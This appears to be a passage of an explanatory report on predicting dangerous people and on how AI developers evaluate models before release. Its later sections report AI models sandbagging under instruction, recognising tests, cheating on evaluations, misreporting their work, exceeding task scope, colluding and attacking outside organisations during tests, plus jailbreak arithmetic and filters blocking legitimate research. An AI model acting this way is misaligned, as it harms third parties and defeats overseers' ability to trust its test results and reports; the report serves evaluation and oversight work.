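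A group's reoffending rate can fall over time even if nobody in it changes. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 released men have a 50% chance of reoffending in any five-year period, and the other 700 have a 5% chance. The overall rate is 18.5% in the first five years. By the third five-year period, it is 9.8% among the men who have not yet reoffended, because most of the higher-risk men have already reoffended and are no longer counted.

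A man who has gone ten years without a new offence belongs to a group with a much lower risk, whether he has changed or was never one of the riskier men. The lower risk matters more to an official deciding his case than the reason for it, but a label based on his original conviction doesn't reflect the ten years since.

### Whose mistakes become public?

Like the psychiatrists Castel described, most officials who make these decisions would be blamed for releasing a killer but not for confining a harmless man. The law can add to the pressure to confine. *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* describes how the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* decision confirmed that psychiatrists could be liable for harm their patients did to others, and how this and other litigation made doctors more risk-averse.

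Inquiries have a similar effect, because governments hold them after killings and almost never after an unnecessary detention. The public and officials therefore hear in detail about people who should perhaps have been detained, and very little about people with similar records who went home and harmed no one. If officials respond by lowering the threshold for detention, they will miss fewer dangerous people and detain more harmless ones, but only the first change will show up in later inquiries.

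Mistaken confinement can become a scandal when the people affected can protest. Munro and Rumgay cite British child protection, where public anger over children killed by their parents led social workers to intervene on weaker evidence. In Cleveland, in north-east England, social workers removed a large number of children on suspicion of sexual abuse, which outraged the public. Parents can complain to newspapers and members of Parliament. A detained patient can complain too, but he can't prove he wouldn't have harmed anyone.

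### Why most offenders come from lower-risk groups

A small high-risk group may commit only a minority of offences. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of committing a violent offence and the other 9,500 each have a 2% chance. About 50 people in the high-risk group and 190 of the others would then commit one. An official who identified the high-risk group perfectly would still miss nearly four-fifths of the violent offenders.

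The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose found this pattern in heart disease, where many cases occur among the large number of people at only moderate risk. To prevent most cases, doctors have to intervene with a great many people who each gain very little. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

Some mental illnesses raise the risk of violence, but *Chief complaint*, a guide for clinicians on assessing homicidal patients, cites an estimate that as little as 4% of violence in the United States is attributable to mental illness. By that estimate, a treatment that removed all of the extra risk would still leave about 96% of the violence.

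A large group of lower-risk people will keep producing offenders, and each one can look afterwards like someone officials should have spotted. In most cases, though, officials may have had no more reason to worry about that person than about thousands of others.

### The warnings before Southport

Some killings do follow specific warnings that officials could have acted on at the time. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured other people at a children's dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) lists what the authorities had known about him:

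- In October 2019, aged 13, he repeatedly took a knife to school, intending to use it.
- That December he went to his former school with weapons, planning to kill a particular pupil. He couldn't reach that pupil and attacked another with a hockey stick.
- In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone, but they did not arrest him.

His school had also referred him three times to Prevent, the government programme to stop people from becoming terrorists. Police closed all three referrals without sending him to the panel that arranges help.

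The inquiry found that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed. Agencies repeatedly closed his case or passed it on, and important facts were lost in the process. The two probationary constables who dealt with the bus incident knew very little about his past. The inquiry found that if they had arrested him, police would probably have searched his home and found a terrorist training manual and seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin. It concluded that if suitable arrangements and resources had been in place from December 2019, it was "highly likely" that the attack would not have happened.

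The chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, wrote that the attacker's path to violence was "signposted repeatedly and unambiguously", according to CBS News' *U.K. knife attack that killed 3 girls in Taylor Swift-themed dance class*. The knives and the stated intentions were on record years before the attack, although Fulford knew how the case had ended, which can make such a path look plainer than it was at the time.

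Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, was more cautious. He reviewed Prevent's handling of this case and of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014 and who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. He wrote that whether different decisions might have spared the victims "will never be known", a passage quoted in Parliament's official record (Hansard, 2025). Ali had hidden his beliefs at his one meeting with a mentor, and Anderson could not be sure that better work would have prevented a crime several years later.

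The two conclusions about Southport conflict less than they seem to, because Anderson looked mainly at Prevent's decisions between 2019 and 2021, while the inquiry also covered the bus incident and the week before the attack. In that week, the attacker's parents learned that he was collecting deadly weapons and still intended to attack someone outside the home. The inquiry concluded that he would not have been free to carry out the attack if his parents had told the authorities. That conclusion is more convincing than the claim about 2019, because it requires a guess about a few days rather than nearly five years.

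The inquiry also found that the attacker's autism increased his risk and that agencies had wrongly treated it as an excuse for his behaviour. But it warned against associating autism in general with violence. Searching his file for warning signs after the attack would encourage that mistake.

### Where risk is highly concentrated

Statistical prediction can also find a small group at very high risk. In a 2022 paper, Sara Heller and colleagues used police records on almost 644,000 people in Chicago to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, about 13% were shot, a rate 130 times that of the average Chicagoan.

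This is a much stronger result than most instruments described so far have achieved, and it goes against the idea that serious violence is too rare to predict. However, the model predicted who would be shot, not who would shoot someone. About 435 of the 500 people were not shot, and the 65 who were made up only a small share of the city's shooting victims.

Heller and colleagues recommend using such predictions to offer social services. They estimate that it would be worth spending up to $123,500 on each of the 500 people if this halved their risk of being shot. A wrong prediction would then waste money rather than take away someone's liberty. Police could not use the same list to justify 500 arrests, since most of the people on it were not about to be shot, let alone shoot anyone.

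### Acting on a threat

A police officer who finds a boy with a knife and hears that he wants to stab someone does not need a risk score. Carrying the knife may already be an offence, and the officer can take it away, search the boy's home and find out who he wants to stab. Each step produces new evidence about this boy, and most can end within days if the officer finds nothing.

Screening a population starts with people who may have said and done nothing alarming. A risk score flags some of them because they resemble earlier offenders. An official who investigates a flagged person may find no plan or weapon, but that is weak evidence that he is safe, because he might form a plan later. The official therefore has no obvious point at which to stop watching him.

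Most people who make threats don't carry them out either, and the base-rate formula still applies to them. But a specific threat usually puts someone in a much smaller and riskier group than a general risk score does, and a search or a conversation needs far less justification than months in custody. So officials can reasonably take every specific threat seriously while expecting that most won't be carried out.

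The difference matters for British policy. The Southport Inquiry recommended that its second phase consider which single agency or structure should monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm. If this body takes children who have carried weapons or said they intend to hurt someone, it will mostly be following up threats. Anderson recommends that Prevent also accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology. Many more teenagers probably fit that description than will ever attack anyone. A category this wide may be acceptable for offering help, but it would be a poor basis for detention.

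## How do capability evaluations decide whether an AI model is released?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most powerful models run these evaluations before a release, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers or automate AI research. The results affect which safeguards the company adds and who may use the model. Developers separately test a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do.

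Each company writes its own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

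### From a route to harm to a decision

The procedure starts with a description of how serious harm could happen. One of Anthropic's examples is a team that wants to make a new kind of biological weapon. It has money and capable scientists but can't recruit any of the few specialists who would know how to make one. A model that could do the specialists' work would remove the main obstacle.

The company then turns the description into a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one, called CB-2, for novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expert from the design of the weapon to its use. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches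 the lower threshold for known weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean building a weapon. Testers choose tasks that stand in for parts of the work. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company used long virology problems, attempts to get DNA orders past a supplier's screening, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model.)

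A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers therefore try what a determined attacker would, such as giving the model tools, removing its training to refuse, or letting it attempt a task many times. For example, a model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, which helps an attacker who can recognise the right answer.

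In a 2024 policy revision, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also dropped a rule that testers should leave a fixed safety margin below each threshold, because the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Virginia's law on sexually violent predators specifies a score, but no score settles the question for an AI model. Since 2024 Anthropic has asked its staff to argue from all the evidence, reasoning that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. Its chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model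 needs. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for an outside review at other times.

The last step is to add safeguards or limit the release. Developers screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and they give vetted users wider access. They also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards.

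OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI explains what High means in *Strengthening cyber resilience* and what Critical means in *Path to Astra* (2026). Both definitions refer to zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, and to exploits, which are working methods of attack.

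| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High (cybersecurity) | Develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Add safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical (cybersecurity) | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Add safeguards during development as well |
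| Anthropic: CB-1 | Help people with basic training make or obtain known weapons | Use classifiers, access controls and stronger security |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist in making a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and propose early-warning policies |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, improve security and obtain outside review |

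A model can cross every threshold in the table and still be released if the company thinks its safeguards are good enough.

### Checking a test task against the laboratory

A model may answer virology questions well and still be little help to someone who has never used a pipette. Researchers have to test this by giving people laboratory work and seeing whether the model helps them do it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

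Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but that difference could still be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

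The trial is also only a partial check on the written tests. If models that score higher on virology questions are more useful in the laboratory, novices should do better with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one. To test this, researchers would need to run the trial with several models of different ability.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so its results may not apply to the models of 2026. This problem will recur, because laboratory work takes months and developers can release new models within weeks of each other. The trial also provides no evidence about CB-2, which concerns trained scientists, because its participants were novices.

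### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

Success in these tests is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails to write a working exploit might have succeeded with better prompting. Developers therefore often cannot determine whether a model has reached a threshold. They may then treat the threshold as reached, which is known as precautionary classification.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that its policy was meant to guard against. OpenAI went further and began planning as though every new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

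The threshold from the section on confinement explains why this can be sensible. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. A tester who is 90% sure that a model isn't dangerous should still recommend them. However, nobody knows the real ratio, and developers don't usually publish the probability that a model is dangerous.

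The precaution with Opus 4 may have been reasonable even though novices in the Hong trial gained very little from models of about the same date. Anthropic had to decide before the trial began, and the trial was too small to rule out substantial help from the models.

Precaution also makes the labels harder to interpret. When a company says it "treats" a model as having some capability, testers may have seen that capability, or they may have been unable to rule it out. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

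### Promises that depend on competitors

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed release only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were ready.

The company dropped that unconditional promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a real problem, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

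Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is clearest at CB-2. Anthropic recommends that developers at this level show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past their safeguards or steal the model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has that lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold. A model that could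 help design a new weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its executives.

The research threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic revised it in July 2026 to specify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace of progress stays the same.

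Under its framework, OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. But it may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to an April news report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework at that time and now handles it through its usage rules. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

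Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework follows a similar procedure. It sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Before externally launching a model that has reached one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a documented argument that the company has reduced the risk enough. The February 2025 version said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

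### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a firmer finding than its earlier "cannot rule out". Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Those flaws were already public, so Astra might have seen solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In this test, Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

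In the expert-led work, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it produced a web file that, once opened, let it run commands on the computer running the browser. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. But the Critical definition requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, without human intervention. The published examples cover only a few products, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped. The company was probably extrapolating from what it had seen or relying on unpublished evidence. Extrapolating was reasonable here because an error would have led to unnecessary safeguards.

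OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September despite the finding. Its framework required it to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development, including pausing some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI concluded that the risk was now low enough.

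In one misuse test, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid having the account flagged, but the calculation shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone.

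OpenAI also limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else has the restricted version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software will stop.

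The capability tests therefore determined Astra's category, but its release depended on a separate judgement about safeguards. That judgement is harder for outsiders to check, because the framework does not specify how much risk may remain once a company has "sufficiently" minimised it.

### Claude Opus 5.5, between two thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) says the company treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers, so the model did not count as "highly capable" and the promises to delay did not apply.

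Anthropic based its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model on the biological and chemical tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses would still prevent Opus 5.5 from replacing a scarce expert.

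Comparing a new model with a very similar earlier one is sensible, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the earlier finding depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, which involved designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Developers will find it hard to repeat labour-intensive tests for every release, which makes comparison with the previous model more tempting. If they rely on comparison for many releases in a row, modest improvements could add up until a model crosses the threshold, even though no single step looked important.

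The wording of the threshold also changed shortly before these decisions. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

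Outside organizations tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Frontier Design among them. According to the system card, external testing supported the finding on AI research, which is separate from whether the model could help make a weapon.

The classification does not fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic treats both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 models, but gave them different biological protections. Sonnet 5.5 has those used for Claude Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded set developed for the Fable models, which covers more kinds of request. The policy prescribes this kind of expansion for CB-2 models, so Anthropic seems to have adopted at least part of the stricter treatment for Opus 5.5 without finding that the model needed it. If so, a mistaken CB-2 finding would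 matter less than it first appears.

These precautions block or divert some users' work. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that biologists whose research is affected can apply for wider access. Anthropic says it has temporarily left a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives.

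Anthropic had already loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August. The filters blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after the change, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The company evidently decided that most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary.

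## Which limits of predicting dangerous people apply to evaluating AI models?

A filter that blocks a biologist's harmless question makes much the same mistake as a risk score that flags a harmless defendant. Decisions about a whole model are harder to compare with decisions about a person, because evaluators mostly test what a model can do, while courts try to predict what a defendant will do. No published study seems to compare the two practices directly, so the comparison in this table is an inference from the evidence on each.

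| | Assessing a person's risk | Evaluating an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What officials or testers measure | The chance of a future offence | Mainly an ability, and separately a tendency |
| Population | Thousands of people with similar records | A few leading models, each of which can run many times |
| Outcome used for checking | A new arrest or conviction | Success or misbehaviour on test tasks |
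| Past cases | Hundreds of follow-up studies | Many test runs, but hardly any catastrophes |
| False positive | A flagged person who would not have offended | A restricted model that lacks the ability, or would have done no harm |
| False negative | An unflagged person who offends | A model that does serious harm after passing its tests |
| Who bears a false positive | The flagged person and his family | Users with legitimate work, and the developer |
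| Who bears a false negative | Victims of the offence | Anyone the model harms, including people who never used it |
| Can officials or developers reverse the decision? | They can release the person, but can't give back the lost time | They can widen or withdraw access, unless they have published the weights |

### Watching a model succeed

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". How often it will try is a separate question. A tester who watches a model break into a computer has therefore established an ability, regardless of how many other models share it. This finding doesn't depend on a base rate, unlike predictions of serious violence, which is so rare that most flags for it are wrong.

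On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a demonstration of this kind. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

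If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Courts don't have evidence like this about a defendant, because they can't release the same person 12 times under the same conditions.

But Zero Energy is only a proxy for a real network, as an arrest is a proxy for an offence. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services or real users, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test shows what the models could do on one network, and applying that result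 to other networks takes judgement, as it does when a court uses a risk assessment instrument developed in another country.

On less direct tests, such as written virology questions, a high score can be a false positive in the ordinary sense.

### When a model fails

In the 2012 review of risk assessment instruments, a low rating was fairly good evidence that someone was safe, but a high rating was weak evidence that they were dangerous. In direct capability tests, a pass tends to be stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that has an ability may still fail if the testers do not draw it out (incomplete elicitation). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* makes the same point by distinguishing competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it.

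The time and computing power that testers allow can determine the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a tester who stopped every run at five hours would have recorded no successes. In other tests, AISI found that raising the computing limit changed how difficult a task agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using tools) could complete and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it is less able than the Astra models, but weaker evidence that it could never solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or better tools.

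*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. This supports the developers' practice of adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold.

A success can also mislead if the model cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached the right answer before counting it as a success.

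Models might also fail evaluations on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The testers had told it to do this, so the result is evidence that Astra can sandbag, not that it tends to. But it makes a low score from a model this capable less reassuring.

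### Models that recognise a test

A prisoner who wants parole has a reason to behave well in front of an assessor. Instruments like the PSA avoid this problem by using only official records, which an interview can't change. A new model has no comparable record. Testers can study its training and how earlier models behaved, but they have to rely heavily on its behaviour in tests, and it may detect that it is being tested.

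In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that signs of the model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a fall in mentions doesn't necessarily mean that fewer tests were recognised. According to the trade site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Testers look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI found that Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol could. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

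Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and on 10% of other tasks, and it correctly classifies 80% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, but the rate in ordinary use is 10%. Running more tests would not fix this, because it would reduce random error but not the bias.

The bias can also go in the other direction. A model that takes its target to be imaginary may attack it more readily than it would attack a real company.

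### What a model tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from universities, non-profits and AI companies, distinguished tests of a model's dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it tends to use them for harm. Capabilities and tendencies can change separately. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models did not reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity but were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended.

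A tendency also needs a different scale, because it can be too weak or too strong, whereas more ability normally helps with a task. One question in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk would choose the option with the best average.

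*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores answers against a lower and an upper limit for this reason. Its method uses instructions to shift a model along a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. If an instruction can shift a model's tendency, that tendency depends on the model's circumstances, much as a patient's risk may depend on whether he stays sober.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI measured models' tendency to attack software outside the permitted scope of simulated security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When it rewrote the instructions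 to spell out what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A court would find the 29.2% much more useful than a defendant's risk score, because it is a rate for Astra itself in that simulation, whereas the score is a rate for people who resemble the defendant. It would take at least 48 runs per model to produce both percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI ran that many, the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's result would be less conclusive, since zero attacks in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

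OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order to AISI. It simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own internal work and flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two results could both be right, because OpenAI mostly observed routine coding, while AISI put the models in a situation much like earlier incidents, with tempting targets nearby. A model can improve in the first setting and get worse in the second. Calling Astra "better aligned" than Sol overall therefore hides its worse result in AISI's test, which matters most to a company it might attack.

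### A shelved model

Evidence about propensity has already led OpenAI to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to the user.

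The press accounts give no rates for this behaviour, so outsiders can't compare the model with GPT-6 Astra or see how far it fell below the standard. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

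OpenAI evidently considered this acceptable in GPT-6.2 but not whatever it saw in GPT-6.1. That may well be reasonable, since Jain said safety and alignment involve trade-offs. But where to draw the line is a policy choice, as it was when Virginia's legislature picked a score, though Virginia wrote its score into law.

### Harm before a release decision

Unlike adding up a prisoner's convictions, testing a model's hacking ability can endanger people who aren't involved, because the testers give the model tools and ask it to attack something.

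In July 2026, OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, using models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

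Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

The 700 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, and many of the others may never have discovered that they could communicate. But the vast majority of the agents active on the shared message board on the afternoon of 11 July took part. The rate can therefore be low across all agents but very high in particular circumstances, and a tester who never creates those circumstances will not see the high rate.

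METR also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. OpenAI had reported that the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. This could be true of a single agent and still be weak evidence about what hundreds of them could do together. Violence risk instruments also rate one person at a time, but parole boards don't usually have to consider how a large group would act together, whereas AI evaluators may have to consider 700 copies of the same model.

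Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI then found a similar problem in its own work. While it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the reported actions. The software developer Simon Willison finds the result unsurprising, pointing out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the model developers' classifiers.

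AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI cautioning that this does not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly.

Stricter release rules would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the harm came from testing. Precautions during the test itself are more useful, such as isolating it properly and having someone ready to stop it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

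### Where forecasting returns

The harm a model's release will cause depends partly on whether the model can break into a network, but also on what malicious users do with it and what it does without authorisation. OpenAI weighed these last two risks before releasing Astra, and estimating either requires a forecast.

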